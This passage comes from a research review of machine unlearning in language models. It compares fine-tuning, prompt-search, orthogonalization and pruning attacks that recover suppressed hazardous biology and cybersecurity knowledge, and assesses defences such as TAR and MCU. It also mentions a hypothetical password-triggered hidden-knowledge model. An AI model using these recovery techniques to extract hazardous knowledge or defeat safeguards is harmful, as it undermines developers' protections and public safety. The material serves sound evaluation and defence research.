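The attack also recovered most of the accuracy that the published RMU version of Zephyr had lost. Xiao and colleagues later applied it to RMU versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy on cybersecurity questions rose from 28.7% to 54.6%, compared with 57.6% for the original model, for a recovery fraction of 0.90. Accuracy on biology questions rose from 26.7% to 49.8%, compared with 64.0% for the original, for a fraction of 0.62. The lower fraction for biology may partly reflect general damage, because unlearning had cut that model's MMLU score from 65.1% to 45.5%.

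### Facts added by fine-tuning

For the birthdays, the recovery rate was again high for RMU but fell below 35% for gradient difference and random incorrect answers. Guessing alone would give a rate of about 25% if the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, so the attack recovered few of them in those two cases.

Deeb and Roger suspect that this is because the model had learned the birthdays in a short round of fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning often adds a thin layer over a model's existing abilities, and such a layer may be easy to remove. The birthdays are also isolated facts, but that may not be why they were easier to remove, since the attack recovered the exact years of historical events, which are nearly as isolated.

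If the first explanation is right, tests on fine-tuned facts overstate how well unlearning methods work. A developer could find that gradient difference truly removes invented birthdays and wrongly conclude that it would also remove virology learned from many documents in pretraining. Tests on TOFU and MUSE would have the same weakness.

The evidence comes from one dataset, and fine-tuned facts do not always stay forgotten. Yoon and colleagues recovered the names of TOFU's invented authors after gradient ascent had been used to unlearn them. The attack also did recover the birthdays in the first version of Deeb and Roger's dataset, which mistakenly listed a few names more than once with different birth years. They corrected the error after a reviewer asked about duplicates. The results for pretrained facts do not depend on the birthday dataset.

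### Whether the attack supplies the answers

The test depends on T revealing nothing about V. Deeb and Roger checked this for the birthdays by taking a model that had never seen the dataset and training it on T. Its best accuracy on V was 31.2%, slightly above the 25% expected from guessing. Sampling error and the choice of the best result could explain most of that difference.

They could not run the same check on the other datasets, because Llama had learned those facts in pretraining. For WMDP they relied on a filter that dropped questions with similar wording and questions that tested a skill, which left only 785 of 3,260 questions. But questions about unrelated facts can still share patterns. For example, if the correct choice tends to be the most detailed one, a model can learn that from T and use it on V.

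Feng and colleagues found such an effect in TOFU. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about its invented authors and fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on 100 to 500 of them. The model became significantly better at answering questions about other people it could not have known anything about.

This kind of leakage may have raised Deeb and Roger's results on MMLU and WMDP. It poorly explains the results on the Years dataset, where the choices are just four years, as in the birthday questions. A model without the relevant knowledge gained only about six points there, far too few to restore an unlearned model to nearly its original accuracy.

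The cleanest control is a model retrained from scratch without the facts. In *When Forgotten Facts Return*, Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026) use one for knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities such as people and places. They give the unlearned and retrained models the same further training, then subtract the retrained model's gain from the unlearned model's. If the unlearned model gained 30 points and the retrained one 8, only 22 points would count as a failure to forget. The subtraction matters because a model can partly infer a fact it never had from other facts in the graph. By this measure, a model unlearned with GraphDPO, a recent method, regained about as much as the method had removed.

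This control is feasible for language models when the models are small and the facts are invented. Fazel and colleagues note that a model retrained without TOFU's fictitious authors regains nothing about them from harmless fine-tuning. This is compatible with Feng and colleagues' result, because patterns in the answer choices help a model choose a letter but not write an unknown person's name.

Feng and colleagues also question whether recovered accuracy reflects usable knowledge. After fine-tuning attacks on WMDP-Bio, unlearned models largely returned to their original accuracy when scored by the most probable answer letter, but not when scored by the answer whose full text was most probable. The gap was especially clear for NPO.

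The same paper extends the objection to prompts found by search. Łucki and colleagues' 100-token prefix could hold about 1,500 bits. The answers to 55% of WMDP-Bio would take up about 1,430, so a prefix that long could supply them itself. To test this, Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the WMDP-Bio questions until it had memorised them, then used it to search for a prefix. With that prefix placed before the questions, the ordinary version of the model scored 53.8%, up from 39.9%.

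That experiment is inconclusive because the ordinary model already knew some of the biology, so the prefix may have helped it use that knowledge. Łucki and colleagues' search used only six questions, so their prefix is unlikely to have encoded hundreds of answers. But the prefix steered the unlearned model's activations towards those of the original model, which knew the answers, so some information could have passed that way.

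### What a low score would prove

If accuracy on V stays low after retraining, the facts may be gone, or the model may be too badly damaged to answer anything. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports three badly damaged versions of Llama-3.1-8B that gained at most 1.2 points from retraining. A damaged version of Zephyr gained 16.5 points, while its general accuracy rose from 26.3% to 54.5%. The Llama models may have lost the knowledge, or the training may have failed to repair them.

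Deeb and Roger tested whether the attack can miss hidden facts by building a model in which the facts were certain to remain. They taught it random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it reached 98% accuracy. Then they froze those layers and applied gradient difference to the second half. They also made the model keep other birthdays, so that it could not just suppress all birthdays. Accuracy fell to 35% on the birthdays targeted for unlearning and 82% on the others. Retraining on T quickly raised accuracy on the targeted birthdays to 83%.

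This makes the low recovery rates in the main birthday experiment more credible as evidence of removal, since the same attack succeeded when the birthdays were still there. But the experiment tests only one way of hiding them. Deeb and Roger expect the attack could fail if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, because restoring the facts in T would then not help restore those in V.

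An unlearning method might also make the model harder to fine-tune. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, which aims to do this by adding noise to the model's representations of harmful text. After trying many training settings, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. An evaluator who tried only a few settings might have concluded that the facts were gone.

A future method could do better on this test, and developers have since designed methods to pass it. But a model could pass while keeping the hazardous facts. For example, it could output them only when the prompt contains a secret password, and keep this behaviour despite every attempt to train it away. Its accuracy on V would stay at chance, but anyone with the password could get every answer, so by Deeb and Roger's definition nothing would have been removed.

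Paraphrasing raises a smaller version of this problem. Yoon and colleagues reworded the forget-set questions in many ways before unlearning TOFU's authors with gradient ascent. After 50 unlearning steps, training on similarly worded questions about other authors no longer brought back any names. Unlearning had suppressed the names about as strongly as the stock phrases around them. This may mean that more of the knowledge was gone, or only that this attack no longer worked.

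An unlearned model can behave like one that never had the knowledge and still retain it in its weights. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained models to imitate the outputs of a model that had never seen the unwanted information. A few steps of fine-tuning undid the unlearning.

The test also cannot measure the removal of skills, because it needs separate facts that reveal little about one another. Deeb and Roger give coding as an example of an ability that is hard to divide into such independent parts. The ability to plan and troubleshoot laboratory work is probably similar, so a method could pass the test on hundreds of biological facts without showing whether it had removed that ability.

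## How the attacks compare on the same models

If the attacks always ranked in the same order of strength, an evaluator could run only the strongest. Fine-tuning might be the strongest, because it can alter every weight, and prompting the weakest, because it leaves the model unchanged. Testing this requires running several attacks on the same unlearned models, because how much an attack recovers also depends on the base model, the unlearning method and the test.

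### Four attacks on Zephyr-7B

Łucki and colleagues compared attacks on three protected versions of Zephyr-7B. The table gives the recovery fractions on WMDP-Bio. The fine-tuning attack used five texts from the forget set.

| Attack | What it changes | RMU | NPO | DPO refusal baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted prompt | Prompt | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Orthogonalization | Activations | 1.01 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
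| Set-difference pruning | Weights | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Fine-tuning | Weights | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.81 |

The attacks rank differently on RMU and NPO. Orthogonalization is the best attack on RMU but comes third on NPO. The prompt ties with pruning on RMU. On NPO, it beats pruning by 5.6 points of accuracy, but its 0.9-point lead over orthogonalization is well within sampling error.

The ranking of the attacks changed again in other tests in the same paper. When the questions were put in the chat template, the prompt became the best attack on NPO, reaching 49.4%, compared with 47.6% for fine-tuning, 47.3% for orthogonalization and 40.1% for pruning. On the cybersecurity questions, pruning recovered 0.95 of the points lost to RMU, while the prompt recovered only 0.51. On NPO, pruning recovered 0.04 and the prompt 0.43. The NPO fractions are rough, because NPO had lowered the cybersecurity score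 by only 9.9 points, but pruning still went from the best attack on RMU to nearly useless on NPO.

Each figure also comes from just one version of an attack, and two versions of the same attack can differ by more than two different attacks do. Fine-tuning the NPO model on ten texts from the retain set, instead of five from the forget set, gave 0.66. Orthogonalization gave 0.57 when the researchers computed the directions from Wikipedia text instead of the original model's activations. Both results are higher than the prompt's 0.47, though a longer search might have found a better prompt.

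Of the four attacks, only the prompt search cannot do without the original model.

### Eleven attacks on 65 models

Che and colleagues made a much larger comparison. They used eight methods to unlearn hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, kept eight snapshots from each training run and added one published model, for a total of 65 models. They attacked each one in 11 ways.

Five attacks changed only the prompt. GCG and AutoPrompt used gradients to search for a prompt, BEAST and PAIR searched without gradients, and the fifth attack used a prefix written by hand. Six other attacks tampered with the model. One altered the token embeddings, one altered the activations of an early layer, and one pruned the 15% of weights that mattered least. The other three fine-tuned the model, one on Wikipedia text and two, in different ways, on biology papers.

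Each attack had to use a single prompt or change to the model for the whole test, so none could be tailored to extract the answer to any particular question.

The table shows the best snapshot for five of the eight methods. RR (representation rerouting) makes the model's activations on hazardous text perpendicular to the original activations, and TAR trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. The last column is a grade out of ten for conversational answers.

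| Method | WMDP-Bio before | Best prompt | Best tampering | Recovery fractions | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 70% | 75% | 71% | – | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.18 and 0.70 | 6.8 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.30 and 1.02 | 7.6 |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.05 and 0.91 | 7.6 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.04 and 0.93 | 1.3 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.02 and 0.19 | 1.2 |

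Tampering restored more accuracy than the best prompt on every unlearned model in the table, usually by a wide margin. RR had the highest unlearning score of the eight methods, and prompts restored little of its lost accuracy, but tampering restored nine tenths of it.

TAR may look like an exception because general damage is hiding knowledge that remains in the model. Its conversation grade fell from 7.8 to 1.2, and Che and colleagues found that it had difficulty producing fluent text. The original model, in the top row, serves as a control for the prompts. The best prompt raised its score by five points, so a gain of one or two points on an unlearned model need not mean that hidden knowledge came back.

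Fine-tuning attacks worked quickly. Che and colleagues write that all of theirs took no more than 16 steps, although their list of settings includes runs of 25 and 50. The most informative run was a single update on 64 papers from the biology retain set. It raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight unlearning methods, far more than a model could have learned from those papers in one update.

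Fine-tuning also took little compute. Che and colleagues count between 1 and 16 forward and backward passes through the model for a fine-tuning attack, compared with 5,120 to 25,600 forward passes for GCG. The work per pass varies between attacks, but by far too little to account for this difference.

The gap between prompts and tampering is probably smaller than it looks in the table, because the prompt attacks were standard ones. Standard GCG fails on RMU for reasons that have little to do with missing knowledge. Łucki and colleagues' adapted search recovered 0.70 from the RMU version of Zephyr, compared with 0.18 for the best of five prompts here. Jang and colleagues' Hindi filler raised all their ELM models to at least 47%, while the best prompt in the table reached 38%. These comparisons are loose because the models differ, but they show that the best prompt tested can be much weaker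 than the best possible prompt.

The tampering scores are also lower bounds. In the replication on six versions of the same base model, fine-tuning on school maths raised a different RMU model's score to 69.5%, above the 57% that Che and colleagues reached with six kinds of tampering.

### Which attacks succeed on the same models

Che and colleagues also asked whether the attacks exploit the same weaknesses. They arranged the accuracy gains in a grid with a row for each model and a column for each attack, and gave more weight to models that had unlearned well. They then used principal component analysis to look for a few patterns that could reproduce most of the grid. Three patterns accounted for 89% of the variation. If the 11 attacks had exploited unrelated weaknesses, explaining that much of the variation would have taken many more patterns.

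Even when one pattern explains most of the variation, the attacks can rank differently from model to model. Suppose attack A gains 10, 20 and 30 points on three models, and attack B gains 15, 20 and 25. One pattern explains all the variation, since B's gains rise exactly half as fast as A's, yet B is stronger on the first model and A on the third. The 89% figure may also make the attacks look more alike than they are, because eight snapshots of one training run are too similar to count as eight independent models.

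Pruning and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, which both change the weights, tended to succeed on the same models as prompts found without gradients, so the attacks did not divide neatly by access, either. The main divide was between fine-tuning on biology papers and all the other attacks, including the other kinds of tampering.

Che and colleagues tested whether tampering with a model could reveal how vulnerable it is to prompts nobody has tried yet. For each model, they compared the better of two biology fine-tuning attacks with the best of the five prompts. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65 models. They repeated the comparison with a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Only the authors affiliated with the institute knew how the attack worked. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65.

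So fine-tuning usually gives a cautious estimate of what prompts can achieve, but it is less reliable for prompts that the evaluators did not design. The same paper reports a clearer exception outside unlearning. On nine chat models, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests, fine-tuning was generally no more successful than Cascade, a private attack by Haize Labs that spreads a request over several messages. Human red teamers also relied on several messages when they attacked RMU, but none of the five prompt attacks on the 65 models did.

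Tampering results can also improve forecasts of how well the most successful prompt attack will work. With four attacks as predictors, allowing tampering attacks among the four raised the correlation between the forecast and the actual result from 0.77 to 0.83. It did not improve forecasts of how well prompt attacks work on average.

### The ranking of unlearning methods changes too

In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested twelve unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found that which method holds up best depends on the attack.

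When Fan, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned models on the forget set for 100 steps, gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO generally kept more of their unlearning than RMU did. When they instead fine-tuned the models for 250 steps on unrelated tasks, such as maths problems and film reviews, RMU resisted better than NPO, judged by multiple-choice accuracy. Gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO also generally resisted an adapted prompt search better than RMU, though the researchers suspect this is because these three methods had damaged the models' writing.

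The result on unrelated tasks contradicts the six-model replication, in which maths problems undid RMU far more completely than NPO. Both studies used the same base model and maths problems, but different unlearned copies. Evidently, one can predict little about how a particular model will hold up from the method alone, because the strength and settings of the unlearning also matter.

The two large comparisons also differ on which kind of fine-tuning most resembles prompt attacks. Fan, Wang and colleagues found that resistance to their gradient-guided prompt search was more closely associated with resistance to fine-tuning on the forget set than to fine-tuning on unrelated tasks. In Che and colleagues' experiments, it was unrelated fine-tuning that resembled prompt attacks, specifically those found without gradients. This difference in prompts may explain the disagreement. Until the question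 is settled, evaluators cannot safely use either kind of fine-tuning in place of prompt tests.

Rounding the weights to 4 bits did not raise either model's score on WMDP. The RMU model went from 27% to 26%, and the NPO model stayed at 28%. On the Harry Potter books in MUSE, the same rounding raised the NPO model's score from 2.1 to 30.3 and lowered the RMU model's from 24.4 to 8.2.

### More access and stronger attacks

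The claim that an attacker with more access can recover at least as much is easy to confuse with the claim that attacks on the weights recover more than prompts do.

Anyone who can fine-tune a model through a provider's service can also send it prompts, and anyone who holds the weights can do both. Each level of access therefore includes all the attacks of the levels below it. If 𝒜 stands for the attacks available at a level and *R*(*a*) for the recovery fraction of attack *a*, then

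$$\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}_{\text{prompt}}}R(a)\;\le\;\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}_{\text{service}}}R(a)\;\le\;\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}_{\text{weights}}}R(a)$$

The best attack available to someone who can fine-tune a model or edit its weights, as well as prompt it, must recover at least as much unlearned knowledge as the best attack using prompts alone. This follows without an experiment, because an attacker with fixed resources and more access can still use all of those resources on prompts. The argument assumes only that the model is the same at each level of access.

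Experiments show that weight-level attacks do not always recover more than prompts do. Pruning recovered less from the NPO version of Zephyr than a prompt did, and rounding recovered nothing on WMDP even though it changes nearly every weight.

The inequality also holds only for the best possible attacks, which may be stronger than any that evaluators have tried. On the NPO model with the chat template, fine-tuning was the strongest attack on weights or activations, with a recovery fraction of 0.49, but the prompt reached 0.55. An evaluator who assumed that weight-level attacks are always stronger would have skipped the prompt and reported 0.49 as the worst case for a published model. Anyone who downloads the model can use the prompt, so the true worst case is at least 0.55. The figure for each level of access should be the highest result from that level and every level below it.

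### The longest answer

All these comparisons depend on what a multiple-choice score means. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. This rule requires no biology. If an attack on the RMU version of Zephyr restored only the habit of picking the longest answer, the recovery fraction would be

$$R=\frac{46-29.9}{64.4-29.9}\approx 0.47$$

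The result for the NPO version is also 0.47. The prompt, orthogonalization and five-text fine-tuning recovered scores between 0.45 and 0.51 from that model, and pruning recovered less. Those attacks may have restored knowledge of biology, but a model that had only regained the ability to compare four answers and pick a likely-looking one could get the same scores. Łucki and colleagues took NPO's resistance as a sign of "deep unlearning". The length rule partly supports that reading, because some of what came back may not have been knowledge, but the full recovery after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples counts against it.

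The prompt and pruning both brought RMU to about 54%, which is above what the length rule achieves. But when O'Brien and colleagues gave three larger models the answer choices without the questions, the models scored between 50% and 55%, so a score in the low fifties is possible without reading the question. Those models have knowledge of biology and can sometimes spot a true statement among false ones, so we can't infer from their scores what a model without that knowledge would get.

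The strongest results on RMU are much more reliable evidence that the knowledge survived unlearning. Orthogonalization returned the model to its original accuracy, and a crude rule seems unlikely to achieve that without the underlying knowledge.

### Stricter versions of the test

O'Brien and colleagues made two stricter versions of WMDP-Bio. For the first, they dropped the 405 questions that all three larger models had answered correctly from the choices alone, which left 868. They used it to test models they had trained from scratch, some on data from which they had removed documents on hazardous biology. The models trained on the filtered data come close to never having learned the material.

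| Training data | All questions | 405 guessable questions | Remaining 868 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strongly filtered | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weakly filtered | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

The filtered models still scored about 40% on the full test, which suggests that a working model never trained on the subject would score well above 25%. Unlearned models often score near 25%, and this is usually taken to mean that no knowledge of the subject remains. However, such a score can mean that unlearning has left the model unable to handle the question at all. An attack that repairs this will raise the score even if it recovers no biology knowledge.

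The stricter version drops the guessable questions, which also removes real evidence of biology knowledge. Filtering lowered accuracy most on those questions, by 24 points in the strongly filtered model, compared with 8.5 points on the rest. If guessing alone explained the high scores on them, the filtered models should have guessed just as well, so knowledge of biology must help too.

The second, stricter version hides the answer choices from the model. The evaluator measures the probability the model assigns to the text of each answer, adjusts for length and takes the most probable one. This works for 1,076 of the questions. The others, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer, make sense only when the choices are shown.

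O'Brien and colleagues altered the filtered models' activations, using 32 practice questions to find a change that made correct answers more likely. The attack was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions but failed when the choices were hidden. They suspect that it taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests. An evaluator who saw the same rise in scores on an unlearned model would probably have mistaken it for the return of suppressed knowledge.

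Practice with the format does not always have this effect. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice questions, after removing those with hazardous biology, accuracy on the 868 questions rose by only about two points, with or without filtering. More practice explains little of the gain in accuracy for models that already know the format, though it may explain more for an unlearned model that has stopped answering properly.

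### Right letters, unusable answers

An attacker wants explanations and instructions, and a model can pick the right letter on a multiple-choice question without being able to write either. Feng and colleagues report that the adapted prompt's score on RMU falls from 53.9% to 26.3% when the evaluator judges what the model writes. Much of the apparent success evidently depends on choosing a letter, though calculating a recovery fraction would require the original model's written score.

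Łucki and colleagues' results with respelled questions show the same gap. Respelling almost restored the RMU model's multiple-choice accuracy, but its perplexity on the original model's written answers was still about 16 times the original model's, down from about 1,600 times.

In the six-model replication, only 40% of the answers that orthogonalization recovered from RMU came with sound reasoning, compared with 47% for the hardened variant. Another 37% of RMU's explanations contradicted the chosen answer or made no sense, compared with about 7% for the original Llama model. Counting only the well-reasoned answers would lower RMU's recovery from 57% to roughly 25%, although the sample was small.

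NPO is especially prone to this problem. Fan, Wang and colleagues found that unlearning had pushed the scores of all four answer letters to similarly low values, far below those of the tokens in the malformed text the model wrote. When the four scores are nearly equal, a small disturbance can change which letter scores highest. An attack might therefore change many answers without making the model better able to discuss the subject.

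They also scored written answers on whether each implied the correct answer. The original model scored 0.70, RMU 0.16 and NPO 0.02, although the two unlearned models had nearly the same multiple-choice accuracy. NPO's near-zero score does not prove that it removed more knowledge than RMU, because a model that writes nonsense would score zero whatever it knows. A multiple-choice test is better at finding knowledge in such a model, though a written test is closer to what an attacker wants.

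The choice of test can even reverse a comparison between methods. Feng and colleagues searched for short strings that made a model give the right answer to each of 100 WMDP-Bio questions. When the model only had to prefer the correct letter over the other three, both RMU and NPO made the search slightly harder than with the original model. When the model had to write out the answer, RMU still made success less likely, but NPO made it more likely.

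WMDP scores also have limits as a measure of hazardous knowledge in general. *SHRED* (2026) compared the benchmark's correct answers with the texts in the forget set. In biology, 92.9% of the answers shared at least one long word with those texts, but in cybersecurity only 46.1% did, and many of the matches were coincidental. A large drop in the cybersecurity score may therefore mean that unlearning disrupted the whole subject, including knowledge the texts never covered.

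Che and colleagues also tried a different test of hazardous biology, from the UK AI Security Institute. Models that scored well on WMDP-Bio tended to score well on this test too, with a correlation of 0.64. After the researchers accounted for this correlation, most tampering results on WMDP-Bio did little to help predict scores on the other test, except those from pruning and from fine-tuning on Wikipedia text.

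### Unequal budgets

Published fine-tuning attacks also differ enormously in size. O'Brien and colleagues collected the largest settings that each study reported:

| Study | Most examples | Largest batch | Most steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 15 | 4 | 8 |
| Che and colleagues | 128 | 64 | 16 |
| Deeb and Roger | 628 | 4 | 1,570 |
| Łucki and colleagues | 1,000 | 1 | 3,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 80,000 | 16 | 10,000 |

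The batch size is the number of texts the model processes in one step. Multiplying the batch size by the number of steps gives at most 32 texts for Hu and colleagues and 160,000 for O'Brien and colleagues, a factor of 5,000. The row for Che and colleagues is based on their statement about 16 steps, so it leaves out their longer runs.

An unlearning method that withstands eight steps of fine-tuning may fail at eighty, so its resistance means little unless the number of steps is reported. Failure after a very long attack is weak evidence that the knowledge was still in the model, because ten thousand steps on biology papers can teach a model the subject from nothing. Failures are therefore most convincing after very little fine-tuning, such as the single step on 64 papers, while a success would be most convincing if the method withstood a very long attack.

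Counting training steps and examples does not work for every attack. Orthogonalization and pruning involve no training, but both work best with a sample of hazardous text. Feng and colleagues propose that evaluators state an "injection budget", a limit on how much information an attack may feed into the model. Evaluators could then compare a 100-token prefix with a fine-tuning set of five papers by how much each could have taught the model. Feng and colleagues concede that their own estimates are rough. These estimates count the bits in a prompt and the gains from patterns in the training questions.

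## Defences designed to survive changes to the weights

RMU and NPO were not designed to withstand changes to the weights, so another method might still succeed where they failed. Some researchers have tried to make unlearning more robust, mostly by anticipating an attacker's fine-tuning. Others leave hazardous material out of the pretraining data so the model never learns it.

### TAR and simulated attacks

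In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which repeatedly attacks the model during training and adjusts it until the attacks stop working. They assume an attacker who has the weights but limited compute, such as enough for 500 steps of fine-tuning. An attacker with much of the compute needed for pretraining could train an unprotected model instead.

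TAR's first stage is ordinary unlearning. It pushes the activations on hazardous text towards random vectors, much as RMU does, but with a different vector for each token. This stage alone gives little protection against fine-tuning attacks, which raised accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 27.3% to an average of 61.6%.

The second stage consists of two loops, one inside the other:

1. In the inner loop, TAR plays the attacker. It copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps, for example on hazardous text.
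2. At points along this path, it measures how well the copy resists the attack and computes which changes to the copy's weights would make it resist better.
3. In the outer loop, TAR applies those changes to the weights from before the attack, together with changes that preserve ordinary behaviour. It then discards the copy and starts again, 750 times in all.

If θ stands for the weights and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack, the objective is

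$$\min_{\theta}\;\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The first loss is low when the attacked model still predicts hazardous text badly, and the second is low when the unattacked model behaves normally. The two λs set the relative importance of these losses.

The third step relies on an approximation. An exact calculation would trace how a change to the original weights affects all 64 steps of the attack, which takes too much computation for a model with billions of weights. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift. Suppose an attack moves one weight from 2.0 to 2.3, and the attacked model would resist better if that weight were slightly lower. TAR then lowers the original 2.0 slightly, assuming the attack would still add 0.3.

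The choice of loss also matters. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to maximise the attacker's prediction error, the error became huge in the first few steps of the attack but was low again in later steps. They therefore maximised entropy instead, which is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly over all tokens. With this loss, the simulated attacks eventually failed at every step.

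Tamirisa and colleagues tested the result on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 26 fine-tuning attacks. The table gives the average accuracy on WMDP-Bio after the attacks. General ability is the MMLU score, excluding subjects close to the unlearned one.

| Method | General ability | WMDP-Bio before | WMDP-Bio after | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 67.3% | 70.5% | – | – |
| RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% | 0.86 |
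| LLMU | 65.5% | 29.9% | 61.3% | 0.77 |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 0.17 |

The protection lowered the model's general ability by 12.6 points. Placing less weight on resisting attacks raised general ability to 62.5%, but it also raised accuracy after the attacks to 39.9%.

The defence works best against attacks simulated during its training. An earlier version failed against an attacker who trained the model first on the retain set and then on hazardous text, which brought accuracy to 58.7%. When the inner loop included a short version of this attack, accuracy after the attack fell to 29.7%. Developers can therefore patch a known weakness, but this result provides little evidence that the defence resists attacks they have not anticipated.

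### The dispute over data order

The first version of the TAR paper claimed that TAR resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) reran three of the TAR paper's attacks on the published model, using the original code. They ran each attack five times with different random seeds, which changed the order of the training texts.

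According to the TAR paper, two of these attacks failed completely and the third reached about 45% on WMDP-Bio. Those results fell within the range of the reruns, but each attack's best run exceeded 60%. An attacker can repeat an attack until it works, so the best run matters more than a typical one.

The original results already showed a similar problem, which was that low-rank fine-tuning largely broke the defence. The headline figure hid this because it averaged over 28 attacks, 20 of which used the same kind of training on the same dataset with different settings.

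Qi and colleagues also found that some attacks failed because the first few steps of fine-tuning produced extremely large gradients, which probably moved the weights too far and damaged the model. When they changed the training schedule to keep the early steps stable, the attack recovered most of the lost accuracy every time. TAR had made the model hard to train without removing the knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues' own observations fit this explanation, since the attacks that failed to restore hazardous knowledge also left the model with low general ability.

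Fine-tuning on TAR's retain set, which should not contain the unlearned material, also restored most of the accuracy. This is further evidence that TAR suppressed the knowledge rather than removing it, although the retain set still covers biology.

Tamirisa and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper that a software library had been overriding their random seeds, so the test attacks presented texts in orders already used in TAR's training. After fixing this, they confirmed that results varied at 1,000 steps. At 500 steps, the defence held across different orders in nearly all attacks. The revised results are for 500-step attacks, averaged over three seeds.

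The developers also found hazardous text in the data they had used to preserve general ability. The first published model scored near chance in the standard test, but above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the questions in a chat template and read the written answers. The retrained model no longer had this weakness, but it treated harmless biology questions as dangerous.

The reply supports the narrower claim that TAR delays many fine-tuning attacks of up to 500 steps. It does not account for the recovery after training on the retain set, or for the attacks with a steadier start. Che and colleagues' best tampering attack raised their TAR model's score only to 36%, but that model could barely write fluent text even before the attack.

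### Flatter and more stable minima

Sharpness-aware unlearning, from Fan, Jia and colleagues, anticipates a much smaller attack. Ordinary unlearning minimises the forget loss at the current weights. The sharpness-aware version minimises the worst value of that loss within a short distance *r* of them:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le r}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta+\delta)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

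The method approximates the inner maximum with a single step in the most damaging direction, so it resembles TAR with a one-step attack. It needs far less computing power than TAR, but prepares the model only for small changes to the weights. It helped NPO withstand brief fine-tuning on 60 examples, a small attack by later standards.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues' invariance-based method is meant to keep unlearned knowledge from returning when customers fine-tune a model for ordinary tasks. During unlearning, it adds a penalty based on one such task, which favours weights that training on the task would barely change. The protection carried over to tasks not used in the penalty, such as judging the tone of reviews. This addresses accidental recovery, but the penalty does not cover material such as virology papers, which an attacker could use to fine-tune the model.

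### Changing minor components

Xiao and colleagues also base a defence, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), on their formula for relearning. If further training quickly reverses changes to the dominant components of the activations, unlearning should change the minor ones. Before computing the forget loss, MCU subtracts the average activation direction and the components that vary most across the forget set, so the loss depends mainly on what remains.

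They applied MCU to RMU and to MLP Breaking, which makes the outputs of certain parts of each layer perpendicular to their original values. They also combined MCU with an earlier technique, CIR (Collapse of Irrelevant Representations), which removes dominant components from the weight updates. They used Deeb and Roger's retraining test as the attack. The figures are for WMDP's cybersecurity questions, on which the original Llama-3.1-8B scored 57.6%.

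| Method | Before attack | After attack | Recovery fraction | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 0.90 | 52.8% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% | 0.87 | 49.3% |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0% | 50.5% | 0.76 | 64.1% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7% | 43.3% | 0.45 | 64.7% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 0.94 | 61.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 0.45 | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 0.18 | 64.7% |

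MCU alone hardly helped RMU, which is hard to reconcile with the theory. This is possibly because MCU changes only the loss, so the weight updates can still alter dominant components, whereas CIR removes those components from the updates directly.

The last row shows the most encouraging result for hardened unlearning. Accuracy stayed within seven points of chance after the attack, and the model lost almost none of its general ability (the original scored 65.1% on MMLU). TAR's recovery fraction was about as low, but it reduced general ability much more.

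The result also comes from one type of attack, chosen by the researchers who designed the defence, as TAR's first results did. The theory suggests that an attacker could reverse the changes to minor components with enough training, although Xiao and colleagues argue that the signal for those components would be too inconsistent to rebuild them reliably. An attack designed with knowledge of the method would be a stronger test.

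### Layered Unlearning

Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, start from the idea that ordinary unlearning creates a single block over all the unlearned facts. Fine-tuning on some of the facts removes the block, so the others return too. Their method tries to create several blocks by unlearning in stages.

Suppose a developer splits the forget set into three parts, A, B and C. The first stage unlearns A while keeping B and C, the second unlearns A and B while keeping C, and the third unlearns all three. The model should end up with one block over A, one over A and B, and one over all three. An attacker who trains the model on B removes the two blocks that cover B, which also exposes C, but the block over A alone keeps A hidden.

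The protection works in one direction only. An attacker who trains the model on A removes all three blocks, because each of them covers A. Qian and colleagues saw this in a small classifier that had unlearned two groups of points, A and B:

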